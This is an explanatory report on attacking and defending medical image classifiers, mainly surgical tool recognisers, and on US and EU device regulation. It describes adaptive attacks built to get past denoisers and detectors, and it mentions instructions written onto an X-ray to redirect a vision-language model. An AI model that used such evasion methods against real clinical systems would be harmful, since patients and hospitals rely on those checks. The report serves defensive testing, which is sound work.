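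Abdulbaki Alshirbaji and colleagues used both kinds of split in their 2022 study. They trained one network on 40 videos and tested it on the other 40. They trained another on about half the images from all 80 videos and tested it on the rest. Only the first result indicates how well a network would do on a new patient. The first two stages of ROBUST-MIS allow a similar comparison. The difference there was just 0.01, but this is weak evidence that the split doesn't matter because the second stage had only four short operations.

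Splitting the data by patient doesn't prevent leakage if every patient's video shows the tool names on screen. *Robust Surgical Tools Detection in Endoscopic Videos with Noisy Data* (Qayyum, Ali and colleagues, 2023) used 24,694 clips of robotic surgery in which a banner at the bottom of the picture named the installed tools. A network could learn to read the banner and ignore the instruments, and it would still score well on new patients. The team trained a separate network to crop the banner out. Testers can check for this kind of leak by covering the edges of the frame and seeing whether the score drops sharply.

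Another mistake is to tune a system for the types of corruption used to test it. SegSTRONG-C's organisers kept the smoky, bloody and dark frames secret but announced the three conditions in advance. Both winning teams tailored their methods to these conditions, and Ding and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to others. Ding and colleagues' customised augmentation has a similar weakness, because they assembled it from the contestants' methods after the contest and then tested it on the same recordings. To estimate how a system will handle unexpected conditions, testers should keep at least one condition, such as a fogged lens, out of development.

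The last common error is to report only the mean over conditions, which can hide large differences between models. SK and the organisers' U-Net had similar average Dice scores across blood, smoke and low light (0.78 and 0.79), but SK was better by 0.11 under blood and worse by 0.16 in low light. The better choice for a surgeon therefore depends on whether they expect heavy bleeding or often dim the light.

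A mean over frames can hide even more, so Roß and colleagues also ranked the ROBUST-MIS teams by the fifth percentile of their scores, the level that only the worst 5% of frames fall below. The team ranked first for Dice accuracy came fourth on this measure, at 0.34, and the best team reached only 0.52. Four of the ten teams scored zero, so their systems failed completely on at least one frame in 20. In a gallbladder operation of average length, analysed at one frame a second, that would be about 115 frames.

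## Making a classifier more robust, and what it costs

When a classifier fails an attack test, the team usually retrains it first, because retraining needs no new equipment and no changes to the rest of the system. Retraining for robustness nearly always lowers accuracy on ordinary images somewhat. Many of the other software fixes stop working once an attacker knows about them, though they seem to have smaller drawbacks.

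### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it small after an attacker has made the most damaging change within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no value in δ exceeds ε

Here E is the average over the training images, and the inner maximum is the attack. Nobody can find that maximum exactly for a deep network, so the software runs PGD against the current weights, calculates the loss on the altered images and adjusts the weights to reduce it. It then runs PGD again on the next batch, using the updated weights. Suppose the classifier gives the hook a score of 0.90 in a clean frame and 0.10 in the altered one. Ordinary training would hardly change the weights, because the loss on the clean frame is only 0.11, but adversarial training uses the loss on the altered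 frame, which is 2.30.

Each PGD step requires another gradient calculation. With ten PGD steps, each training step takes 11 gradient calculations instead of one, so EndoNet's 50,000 training steps would need 550,000.

TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, splits the loss into two parts:

L(f(x), y) + β · max KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

The first part rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the answer under attack, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If an attack lowers the hook's score from 0.90 to 0.60, the first part is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With β = 1 the total is 0.33, and with β = 6 it is 1.46. A developer who cares more about clean accuracy can choose a smaller β. The second part doesn't use the correct label, so a team could calculate it on unlabelled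 surgical video, which is much easier to get than labelled frames.

The medical evidence here comes from the first method, not TRADES. Rodriguez and colleagues compared undefended networks of different sizes, then retrained four ResNets with PGD. The table shows accuracy for the smallest and largest of the four.

| Images and network | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | PGD, adversarial training |
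|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, ResNet-8 | 97.43% | 94.01% | 82.14% |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet-50 | 96.90% | 89.90% | 61.11% |
| Skin, ResNet-8 | 95.53% | 88.14% | 82.37% |
| Skin, ResNet-50 | 95.20% | 89.64% | 74.92% |
| Retinal scans, ResNet-8 | 95.53% | 78.12% | 47.28% |
| Retinal scans, ResNet-50 | 95.20% | 88.67% | 67.95% |

At these attack strengths, adversarial training raised accuracy by more than 60 percentage points on chest X-rays, 73 on skin images and 46 on retinal scans. It lowered accuracy on clean images by between about 3 points, for ResNet-8 on chest X-rays, and about 32, for ResNet-32 on retinal scans. The retinal losses are less certain because the paper lists the same clean accuracy on skin and retinal images for each of the four ordinary ResNets, and one set is probably a copying error.

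The advice to choose the smallest adequate network doesn't apply to adversarial training. ResNet-8 was the most robust of the four networks on chest and skin images but the least robust on retinal scans. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the network with the best clean accuracy after adversarial training will probably also be the most robust, and that size matters only when clean accuracies are similar. This fits their three datasets, but they derived it from those same datasets.

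Two of the attack settings probably affected these results. The training attack on skin and retinal images took five steps of ε/10, which can move an image only half of the stated budget from the original, so the networks trained against a weaker attack than the paper implies. In the final test, PGD pushed each image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, but with the four retinal classes, forcing a specific error is harder than causing any error, so the retinal networks may be less robust than they appear.

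Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, compared five designs on 3,297 photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. They trained with a budget of 2/255 and tested at 4/255. The last column shows accuracy under what they call AutoAttack, although they used only two of its four attacks.

| Network | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | FGSM | PGD | Reduced AutoAttack |
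|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 87.73% | 82.27% | 81.21% | 78.64% | 73.79% |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.55% | 70.15% | 85.61% | 64.70% | 46.97% |
| ResNet-50 | 88.94% | 60.15% | 82.73% | 66.21% | 27.88% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.03% | 46.52% | 80.76% | 46.06% | 7.42% |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.15% | 70.15% | 66.36% | 19.85% | 0.15% |

They conclude that designs like ConvNeXt, which borrows ideas from transformers, are much easier to defend than networks built for speed. But three of the five retrained networks did better under FGSM than on clean images, which should not happen. ResNet-50 scored more than 22 points higher under attack. On clean images, EfficientNet-B2 did worse than a program that called every lesion benign, which would be right about 55% of the time.

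One known cause is label leaking. The attack uses the correct label to decide which way to push each pixel, so a network trained on attacked images can learn to read the label from the perturbation and then do badly on unperturbed images. A bug in the training code could also be the cause. Either would make the ranking of designs unreliable, and the team trained each network only once.

The ConvNeXt result is more believable because its accuracy falls steadily as the attacks get stronger. Retraining raised its accuracy under the reduced AutoAttack from 12.73% to 73.79%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images by 5.5 points, or about 36 extra errors on the 660 test photographs. If every error mattered equally, retraining would be worthwhile only if attackers altered more than about 8% of the images. No hospital has documented a rate close to that. The case for adversarial training therefore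 depends on errors being most harmful on attacked images, as in a fraudulent claim, or on better accuracy on corrupted images, which Mouton and colleagues found on some datasets.

Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. A network trained at 4/255 has not learned to resist a large shift in brightness, such as the one in the photometric attack on the surgical robot. Training on realistic examples of smoke and blood is a more direct way to prepare a network for them.

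### Cleaning or screening the image

A hospital that bought its classifier from a supplier may be unable to retrain it. The hospital could instead use a separate program to remove perturbations from each image before it reaches the classifier. One candidate is an autoencoder, a network that turns an image into an internal code and then rebuilds the image from that code. If the code can hold only the main features of an X-ray, the rebuilt image should not contain the perturbation.

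Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024), in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, tested an autoencoder defense on chest X-rays of children aged one to five. Three classifiers sorted the X-rays into bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia and normal lungs. Their accuracy was 83% to 86% on unaltered X-rays, 28% to 38% under FGSM and PGD attacks, and 31% to 49% after the attacked X-rays were cleaned. Even the best classifier still misread about half of the cleaned X-rays, though Ashraf and colleagues call the result satisfactory.

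The experiment probably didn't measure an attack. Each attacked test set contained equal numbers of the three classes, so guessing would give 33%, and accuracy stayed near that level at every budget from 0.001 (about a quarter of a grey level) to 0.4 (102 grey levels). A successful attack should push accuracy well below 33%, and one that is too weak should leave it near 84%.

Another table in the paper reports a recall of 0.33 to 0.38 on clean images, averaged over the classes in proportion to their size. Recall averaged this way equals accuracy, so these figures contradict the 83% to 86% accuracy reported elsewhere. The program may have matched its predictions to the wrong labels. If so, the study can't show whether the autoencoder works.

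The design also makes successful cleaning unlikely. The internal code contains 100,352 numbers, twice as many as the 50,176 pixels in the X-ray, so nothing forces the network to discard small details. The team trained it to copy clean images and never showed it a perturbed one. Its copies were also poor. The final validation error corresponds to about 34 grey levels for a typical pixel, more than the largest change allowed by four of the five attack budgets. Ashraf and colleagues don't report how well the classifiers read clean X-rays after cleaning, so the effect on ordinary patients is unknown.

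The usual objection to defences like this is that they work only against attackers who don't know about them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. Ashraf and colleagues didn't test the autoencoder against attackers who knew about it. They prepared all their altered images in advance and then passed them through the autoencoder.

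An adaptive attack would have been easy to run. The attacker treats the autoencoder a and the classifier f as one network and looks for the perturbation δ that maximises the loss L(f(a(x + δ)), y). The autoencoder consists of ordinary layers, so gradients pass through it and PGD needs no changes. An attacker who doesn't have the autoencoder's weights could train a similar one as a substitute.

Cleaning can even reduce accuracy under attack. Ashraf and colleagues summarise a 2022 study by Kansal and colleagues, who tried several denoisers on a COVID-19 classifier. Accuracy improved by as much as 74% in the white-box tests, but none of the denoisers helped in the black-box tests, and one reduced accuracy by 31%.

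A detector flags suspicious images without changing them. Ma and colleagues caught nearly every attack by looking for unusual values in a network's late layers, but warned that an attacker might learn to avoid producing them. Ashraf and colleagues report that Yao and colleagues built such an attack in 2021, which disguises the altered features and worked on X-rays and retinal photographs.

To test a detector properly, the attacker's goal has to include escaping detection. If D(x) is the detector's suspicion score, a suitable attack maximises

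L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · D(x + δ)

and testers try several values of λ. They should count an attack as successful only if the label is wrong and the detector stays silent. They also need to count false alarms on clean images. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of frames would raise about 115 false alarms in a gallbladder operation of average length, even at one frame a second.

### A guarantee, and how small it is

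With adversarial training or cleaning, a failed attack doesn't prove that no attack exists. Certified methods give a mathematical guarantee of robustness. Randomised smoothing is the most widely applicable of these because it works with a network of any design.

The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and asks the network to classify them all. The label with the most votes is the answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the winning class gets a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up gets p₂, Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation smaller than R can change the winner, where

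R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

R is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.25 and a vote of 90% for "hook" against 10% for "no hook", R is 0.125 × 2.56, or 0.32.

The formula comes from the worst-case effect of a perturbation δ, which shifts all the noisy copies together. In the worst case, it shifts them straight towards the region that the network classifies as "no hook", and the share of votes for "hook" falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation and Φ converts standard deviations back into a share. In this example, the share would drop from 90% to 74% at a distance of 0.16 and to 50% at 0.32. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the votes alone cannot guarantee a larger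 distance.

A surgical frame of 227 by 227 pixels has 154,587 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing every value by one grey level gives a distance of √154,587/255, or 1.54. The guaranteed radius of 0.32 therefore covers a change of only about a fifth of a grey level to every value. To get this guarantee, the software had to add noise with a standard deviation of 64 grey levels.

The same radius is more useful against a change confined to a few values. It covers a change of 81 levels to one value, or 8 levels to each of 100 values. It also covers a larger change per pixel on small images, nearly three levels to every pixel of a 28-by-28 greyscale image from MedMNIST. A certificate that looks adequate on MedMNIST may therefore offer little protection for a full-size frame. Cohen and colleagues defend the method by noting that larger images stay recognisable under more noise,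 which allows a larger σ and so a larger radius.

More noise can't close the gap completely. A common test allows every value in the surgical frame to change by up to 4/255, which amounts to a distance of up to 6.17. The software can only estimate the vote from a sample, and even if all 100,000 noisy copies agree, this shows with 99.9% confidence only that the true share is above 99.993%. That limits the radius to about 3.8σ. Covering 4/255 would therefore require a σ of at least 1.6, or more than 400 grey levels, which would hide the frame entirely.

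Cohen and colleagues measured the cost in accuracy on ImageNet. For each radius, they chose the noise level that gave the best guaranteed result.

| Guaranteed radius | Correct without an attack | Correct and guaranteed | Noise (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A photograph resized to 224 by 224 pixels has nearly as many values as the surgical frame, so a change of one grey level in every value falls between the second and third rows. The guarantee would hold for between 19% and 37% of photographs. The true accuracy under attack could be higher, because an image can fail to get a certificate even when no attack on it would succeed.

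Smoothing also takes a lot of computing. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, say that a certificate typically takes tens of thousands of runs of the network per image, and that the network often must be trained on noisy images first. If one run takes a millisecond, 50,000 runs take 50 seconds, far too long for live video. Their method replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on the network's output probabilities. This reduces the computing required by nearly a factor of ten, and by a factor of up to 494 on small devices. They tested it on everyday photographs, so a surgical team would have to check whether it gives similar savings on surgical images. A team could also calculate certificates only during testing and use a few hundred noisy copies per frame in the operating room, where it needs only the label predicted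 most often.

Medical researchers have begun to use smoothing. Ashraf and colleagues describe MedRDF, a 2022 system that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image, so a hospital can add it to an existing classifier without retraining. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) applies smoothing to a vision-language model that answers questions about medical images, and gives the answer the model chooses most often when noise is added to the image. Its guarantee would not protect against instructions written on an X-ray. White text that changes 1,000 pixels of a black border from black to white moves the image a distance of about 32, a hundred times the radius in the hook example.

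*Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply model security. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which decides by vote, so a hospital that certifies it but runs the original network to save time has no guarantee.

### Declining to answer

A recogniser can also leave a frame unlabelled when its prediction is uncertain, so that the surgeon decides. The simplest rule is to abstain when a tool's score is close to the threshold, for example between 0.3 and 0.7. This works for many smoky or blurred frames, but an attacker can aim for a confident error. In the earlier example, the attack lowered the hook's score from 0.90 to 0.10, which is outside that range, so the recogniser would still report "no hook".

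A rule based on scores also needs the scores to be calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, point out that smoothing guarantees the label and not the confidence, so a classifier could keep the right answer under attack while its confidence became meaningless. They sorted predictions into bins by confidence and tried to limit the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin:

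gap under attack ≤ gap on clean images + sampling error + L × R

Here R is the size of the perturbation and L is the highest rate at which confidence changes with the image. The sampling error is about 0.10 for a bin of 200 images and 0.30 for a bin of 20, so the limit is very loose for bins with few images.

Fillioux and colleagues tested the limit on 11 MedMNIST collections with R = 0.1. Where the test images resembled the calibration images, it held in 90% to 99% of bins for their main networks, compared with less than half for two simpler methods. But a certificate should hold in almost every bin. This one can fail because L is estimated from the gradient at the original image, and confidence can change faster a short distance away. The sampling term also allows only for chance variation, not for an attack that makes correct answers wrong. The limits were also loose, typically 0.3 to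 0.5 away from the gap they were meant to bound. On three collections where the test images differed from the calibration images, the limit failed much more often, so it would be least reliable in a new hospital.

GUARDIAN combines several of these methods for surgical video. Khan and colleagues applied adversarial training, image preprocessing and uncertainty estimation to a model that recognises action triplets in robot-assisted surgery. The abstract reports that triplet predictions improved from 8% to 23.58%, but it doesn't specify the metric, the attack or the attack budget.

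If those figures are average precision under attack, the defended model did nearly as well as an ordinary model on clean video, where the best version Cheng and colleagues tested reached 26.3. If they are accuracy, the model still got more than three frames in four wrong. The total also doesn't show how much each defense contributed. Estimating uncertainty doesn't correct labels, so the improvement probably came from the training or the preprocessing, unless the team left uncertain frames out of the score.

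Leaving uncertain frames out of the accuracy figure can make a system look much better than it is. Suppose a recogniser labels 600 of 1,000 attacked frames correctly, then abstains on 300 of the wrong ones and 100 of the right ones. Its accuracy rises from 60% to 83% (500/600) on the frames it still labels, although it now labels 100 fewer frames correctly. Testers should report how often the system abstains alongside its accuracy on the remaining frames. They should also consider an attacker who only wants to disrupt the operation, and who could do so with a perturbation that makes the recogniser abstain on every frame.

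### Protecting the image itself

A scanner can add a digital signature to each image, which the viewing software or the classifier then checks. The signature reveals any change made after signing, though neither it nor any of these repairs stops anyone from altering an image. Signing doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy because it leaves the pixels unchanged.

Neethunath and colleagues note that signatures and watermarks require control over how images are made and distributed, and can't verify images that already exist. A hospital will therefore have both signed and unsigned images for years. If its software accepts unsigned images without a warning, an attacker can delete the signature. If the software rejects all unsigned images, radiologists lose access to old scans. A workable compromise is to record which devices sign their images and reject an unsigned image only if it is labeled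 as coming from one of them.

The processor that adjusts the camera's picture must sign live video after making its adjustments, because they would invalidate any earlier signature. If the recogniser uses only one of the 25 frames in each second, the processor should sign each frame separately, so that the recogniser can check the frame it uses without the other 24.

Access control limits who can reach the images, the training data and the software. Of these measures, only access control gives much protection against poisoned training data or attacks by a supplier's engineer. The table compares the measures against the main threats. Its entries are judgements based on how each measure works.

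| Threat | Adversarial training | Cleaning or detection | Signatures | Access control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic alters its own photograph slightly | helps within the budget | helps until the clinic adapts | only if the camera signs | no, the clinic owns the image |
| Patch on a camera lens | little help | may notice it | no, the camera signs the altered view | helps if it covers the room |
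| Intruder alters a stored scan | helps if the change is small | helps until the intruder adapts | detects it | makes it harder |
| Intruder replaces the recogniser's video | no | may notice it | detects it | makes it harder |
| Insider mislabels training frames | no | no | no | helps, with records of who labelled what |
| Smoke or a new hospital | sometimes helps | may flag unfamiliar images | no | no |

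Smoothing protects against the same threats as adversarial training, but only for much smaller changes. Abstention is most useful in the last row, where no attacker is trying to make the recogniser confident.

A signing camera wouldn't fully stop the dishonest dermatologist, because she could display an altered picture on a good screen and photograph it, and the camera would sign the result. Photographing the screen would lose some of a faint perturbation, so she would need a stronger one, which a robust classifier or a human auditor has a better chance of catching. To guard against her, the insurer needs both signatures and a robust classifier. A hospital worried about intruders on its own network gets more from signatures and access limits than from a robust classifier, because they protect every image whether or not a classifier reads it.

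## What device regulators ask about robustness and security

A manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator before selling a classifier as a medical device. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews it. In the European Union, independent organisations approved by national authorities, called notified bodies, check all but the lowest-risk devices. As of early December 2026, EU law explicitly names adversarial examples, but that rule won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. US law requires connected devices to be secure but doesn't mention attacks on AI models, which the FDA describes only in draft guidance.

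Whether these rules apply depends on what the manufacturer says the product is for. A network sold to warn surgeons during an operation is almost certainly a medical device, but the same network sold to index old surgical videos probably isn't. The insurer's mole classifier may also fall outside device law, because its purpose is to check a bill. If so, device regulators wouldn't review it, even though the dishonest dermatologist has one of the clearest motives for an attack.

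### What US law requires

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to new submissions since March 2023. It covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be open to attack. A tool recogniser on a hospital network would normally qualify. Its manufacturer must:

1. give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses after the device is on sale, including a procedure for disclosing them
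2. maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and release updates, as soon as possible for critical weaknesses
3. supply a list of the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones.

These duties fit ordinary software flaws better than adversarial examples. A programmer can often patch an ordinary flaw without side effects, but retraining a classifier leaves much of its weakness in place and usually reduces its accuracy somewhat. The statute doesn't define when this weakness counts as fixed, so a manufacturer that treats it as a security flaw has to decide.

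The component list has a similar gap, because the statute refers to software components and doesn't mention pretrained weights. Bortsova and colleagues found that starting from public weights can make a classifier much easier for an outsider to attack. Knowing which weights the developer started from would help an attacker as well as a hospital, so the manufacturer should probably tell the hospital in confidence.

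The FDA can also set binding requirements, called special controls, for a particular type of class II device. Class II covers most moderate-risk devices. On 30 November 2026, the FDA published a final order for software that analyses video from capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a tiny camera. According to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026), the controls address risks such as algorithm failure, false positives and electromagnetic compatibility.

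An older rule covers software that marks suspicious growths during a colonoscopy, which is closer to surgical tool recognition because the doctor watches the output live. The manufacturer must test the algorithm on its own and in clinical use, check pixel by pixel whether the device degrades the picture, and measure how much it delays the video. The rule requires good performance under "anticipated conditions of use" but doesn't list particular image corruptions or require tests against adversarial attacks.

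### What the trials of approved products measured

Some products of this type have strong evidence from hospitals that did not supply their training images. EndoScreener, a polyp detector, was trained on images from a hospital in Chengdu, China. *Deep Learning Computer-aided Polyp Detection Reduces Adenoma Miss Rate* (Glissen Brown, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of it on 223 patients at four US medical centres. Each patient had two colonoscopies in a row, one with the software and one without. In the first examination, doctors missed 20.1% of adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) when they used the software and 31.3% when they did not.

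The FDA authorised the GI Genius software in 2021. Its announcement reported results for 263 patients from a trial in Italy. Doctors found adenomas or cancers in 55.1% of those examined with the software and 42.0% of those examined without it.

These trials measured what matters most to patients, but they averaged over whatever the camera happened to show, so their results don't show how a detector performs on the worst frames. Nobody in either trial tried to fool the software. A manufacturer would need separate corruption and attack tests to measure performance under those conditions.

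Public summaries of other devices often contain less. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined 130 AI devices the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. The public summaries for 93 of them didn't report an evaluation at more than one site. Some of those manufacturers may have done such an evaluation without publishing it, and practice may have improved since 2020. Still, a hospital can't assume that an authorised product has passed a test at another hospital.

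### What the FDA recommends

FDA guidance documents describe what the agency would like to see in a submission. They "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities", in the agency's words as quoted by Knobbe Martens. A manufacturer may satisfy the law in another way but should expect the reviewer to ask for an explanation.

The FDA's current security guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), replaced a June 2025 version on 3 February 2026. 24x7 (2026) reports that it includes recommendations for meeting section 524B. The FDA revised the guidance to match new rules on manufacturers' quality systems and issued it as Level 2 guidance, a category for minor changes and clarifications, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026).

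The FDA asks for a threat model, an assessment of the security risks, diagrams of how the system's parts connect, and test results. The tests it recommends include penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the device. It also recommends judging a security risk by how easily someone could exploit it, because past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. The lack of any documented perturbation attack on a clinical system is therefore not a sufficient reason to leave such attacks out of a tool recogniser's assessment.

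The FDA addresses attacks on the model itself in separate draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, released on 6 January 2025. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), the guidance covers the contents of a marketing submission and the design, development, deployment and maintenance of the device. Its cybersecurity section lists seven threats. The examples in the table illustrate these threats for a tool recogniser.

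| Threat in the FDA's draft | Example |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | an insider mislabels clipper frames in the training set |
| Model evasion | a clinic perturbs a recorded operation before submitting it |
| Model inversion or stealing | a competitor sends in many frames and uses the answers to copy the model |
| Data leakage | an intruder obtains patients' videos from the training data |
| Overfitting | someone makes the model depend too closely on its training videos |
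| Model bias | someone adds videos that make the model fail for one group of patients |
| Performance drift | someone changes the incoming video so that accuracy falls |

Performance drift usually means a gradual loss of accuracy as cameras, instruments or patients change, with no attacker involved. The draft covers this ordinary drift as well, and recommends that manufacturers plan how to monitor a device's performance after release. Drift caused by an attacker needs a different response. Retraining on new videos may correct for a new camera, but if an intruder is altering the video, the hospital has to find the intruder.

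The draft asks manufacturers to explain how their security tests suit the model's risks, and gives malformed-input testing and penetration testing as examples. A malformed-input test sends damaged or random data to the software to see whether it crashes, so it would catch a recogniser that freezes on a broken frame. It can't replace PGD or a transfer attack, because random changes to pixels usually have little effect on a classifier's answer. A manufacturer could do both kinds of testing thoroughly without measuring its model's robust accuracy.

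The draft may change before it becomes final. An earlier FDA priority list put the final version on its B-list, for documents that the agency publishes if it has the resources. In April 2026, Michelle Tarver, director of the FDA's device centre, said the centre planned to finish it, according to MedTech Dive. It was still a draft on 2 October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that it had become a top priority for the following 12 months. The FDA also prioritised finalising its September draft guidance on submissions for surgical robots.

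### Changing a model after approval

Retraining a model changes the device, and a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new FDA submission. A manufacturer can avoid this by including a predetermined change control plan in an earlier submission. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make and how it will assess them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

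The FDA finalized its guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). National Law Review reports a further final version from 18 August 2025. The guidance is a recommendation, and manufacturers don't have to use a plan.

The acceptance test in the plan determines which weaknesses a new version may introduce. Suppose a plan lets a manufacturer retrain a tool recogniser every year on videos from new hospitals. The manufacturer may release the new version if balanced accuracy for each tool falls by no more than one point on a fixed set of clean frames. The new version could pass and still be easier to attack than the old one, because the test doesn't measure robust accuracy.

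The same plan would probably block adversarial training, because even the smallest loss of clean accuracy that Rodriguez and colleagues measured would exceed the one-point limit. A manufacturer that expects to retrain for robustness needs to agree in advance on how much clean accuracy it may give up for a given gain in protection.

### The European Union's rule on adversarial examples

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The robustness requirement covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which would include surgical smoke and probably a new camera. The article deals separately, under cybersecurity, with attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how the system performs.

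The cybersecurity rule requires manufacturers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks. These attacks include data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, and inputs designed to cause a mistake, which the article calls adversarial examples or model evasion. Article 13 could also help hospitals, because it requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the manufacturer has tested and that users can expect.

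The phrase "where appropriate" gives manufacturers some discretion. A manufacturer might argue that its recogniser needs no special defence because nobody outside the operating room can reach the video. It is also unclear whether "unauthorised third parties" includes a clinic that perturbs its own recording, since the clinic is allowed to submit videos. A manufacturer that reads the term as excluding the clinic could leave out the most plausible attacker in the threat model for a tool recogniser.

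Article 15 covers only high-risk medical AI products. According to Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026), a medical tool is high-risk if it is a medical device (or a safety component of one) and the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires a notified body to assess it. The MDR puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, which requires a notified body. A recogniser that warns surgeons would therefore normally be high-risk.

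The MDR has applied since May 2021 and will remain in force alongside the AI Act. It requires software developers to follow the state of the art in risk management, information security and testing, and to specify the security measures the software needs. It doesn't mention machine learning or adversarial examples. Until Article 15 of the AI Act applies, a notified body that wants an attack test has to rely on these general duties. Afterwards, it will check compliance with both laws in one assessment.

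### When Article 15 will apply to devices

The EU changed the AI Act's timetable in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. High-risk AI in medical devices now has to comply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. This is one year later than the original date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which was 2 August 2027. Cuatrecasas instead compares the new date with the Act's general date of 2 August 2026.

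A device already on the market by the new date doesn't have to comply until its design changes significantly. Under the Omnibus, this exemption covers a whole product model once at least one unit has been sold or put into use. The exemption may discourage manufacturers from fixing weaknesses, because retraining an old recogniser to resist attacks could count as a significant change and end the exemption.

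Medical devices are still covered by the high-risk rules. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, complained in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI had been exempted and medical devices had not. But the Omnibus lets the European Commission reduce the overlap between the two laws. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Commission may limit Articles 9 to 15 where product law gives equal or better protection. It must adopt the necessary acts by 2 August 2027, a year before the rules apply to devices.

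The Commission could therefore narrow Article 15 before any device has to meet it. It would have trouble showing that the current MDR protects equally well against adversarial examples, because the MDR never mentions them. It might argue that the general duty to follow the state of the art already covers them. That argument would be stronger if notified bodies routinely asked for attack tests.

A separate proposal from the Commission, made in December 2025, would change more. It would revise the MDR to make the device rules the main framework for medical AI (Taylor Wessing, 2026), and move medical devices to the part of the AI Act in which most requirements, including Article 15, don't apply directly. The Omnibus did this for machinery, and the Commission now has to write the relevant AI requirements into the machinery rules, according to Steptoe. Protection against adversarial examples in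 medical devices would similarly depend on what the Commission wrote into the device rules.

On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, to back removing duplicate AI requirements. According to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the committee also wants the Commission to propose rules adapted to AI devices. The full Parliament expected to vote between 14 and 17 December and must then negotiate with the member states in the Council. Manufacturers should plan for August 2028 unless the revision becomes law first.

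The revision could also mean that notified bodies check fewer products. AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi* reports that software for guiding care in non-serious situations could move to class I, where the manufacturer declares conformity itself. A recogniser that drafts a report after a routine operation might qualify, but one that warns surgeons about bleeding probably would not. According to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026), Parliament's earlier draft report was unlikely to widen class I much.

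The United Kingdom doesn't appear to have issued a specific requirement on adversarial robustness. Arnold & Porter describe July 2026 guidance from the MHRA, the UK regulator, on digital mental health products and software that records consultations. The MHRA also published findings from AI Airlock, a programme for working through regulatory problems with AI devices. These documents mostly concern which products count as devices and how to manage them over time.

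### What the standards add

Laws that require an "appropriate level" or the "state of the art" leave manufacturers to find a method, and many use international standards. The standards are voluntary, but following one that a regulator recognises makes it easier to show compliance.

ISO 14971 is the main standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The manufacturer lists what could go wrong, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, reduces the risks that are too high, and keeps checking after release. This process works well for ordinary image corruption, such as smoke. If smoke obscures 10% of the frames that show a clipper, and the recogniser misses the clipper in 30% of those smoky frames, then misses in smoke make up 3% of all clipper frames. The manufacturer can then estimate how often such a miss would lead to harm.

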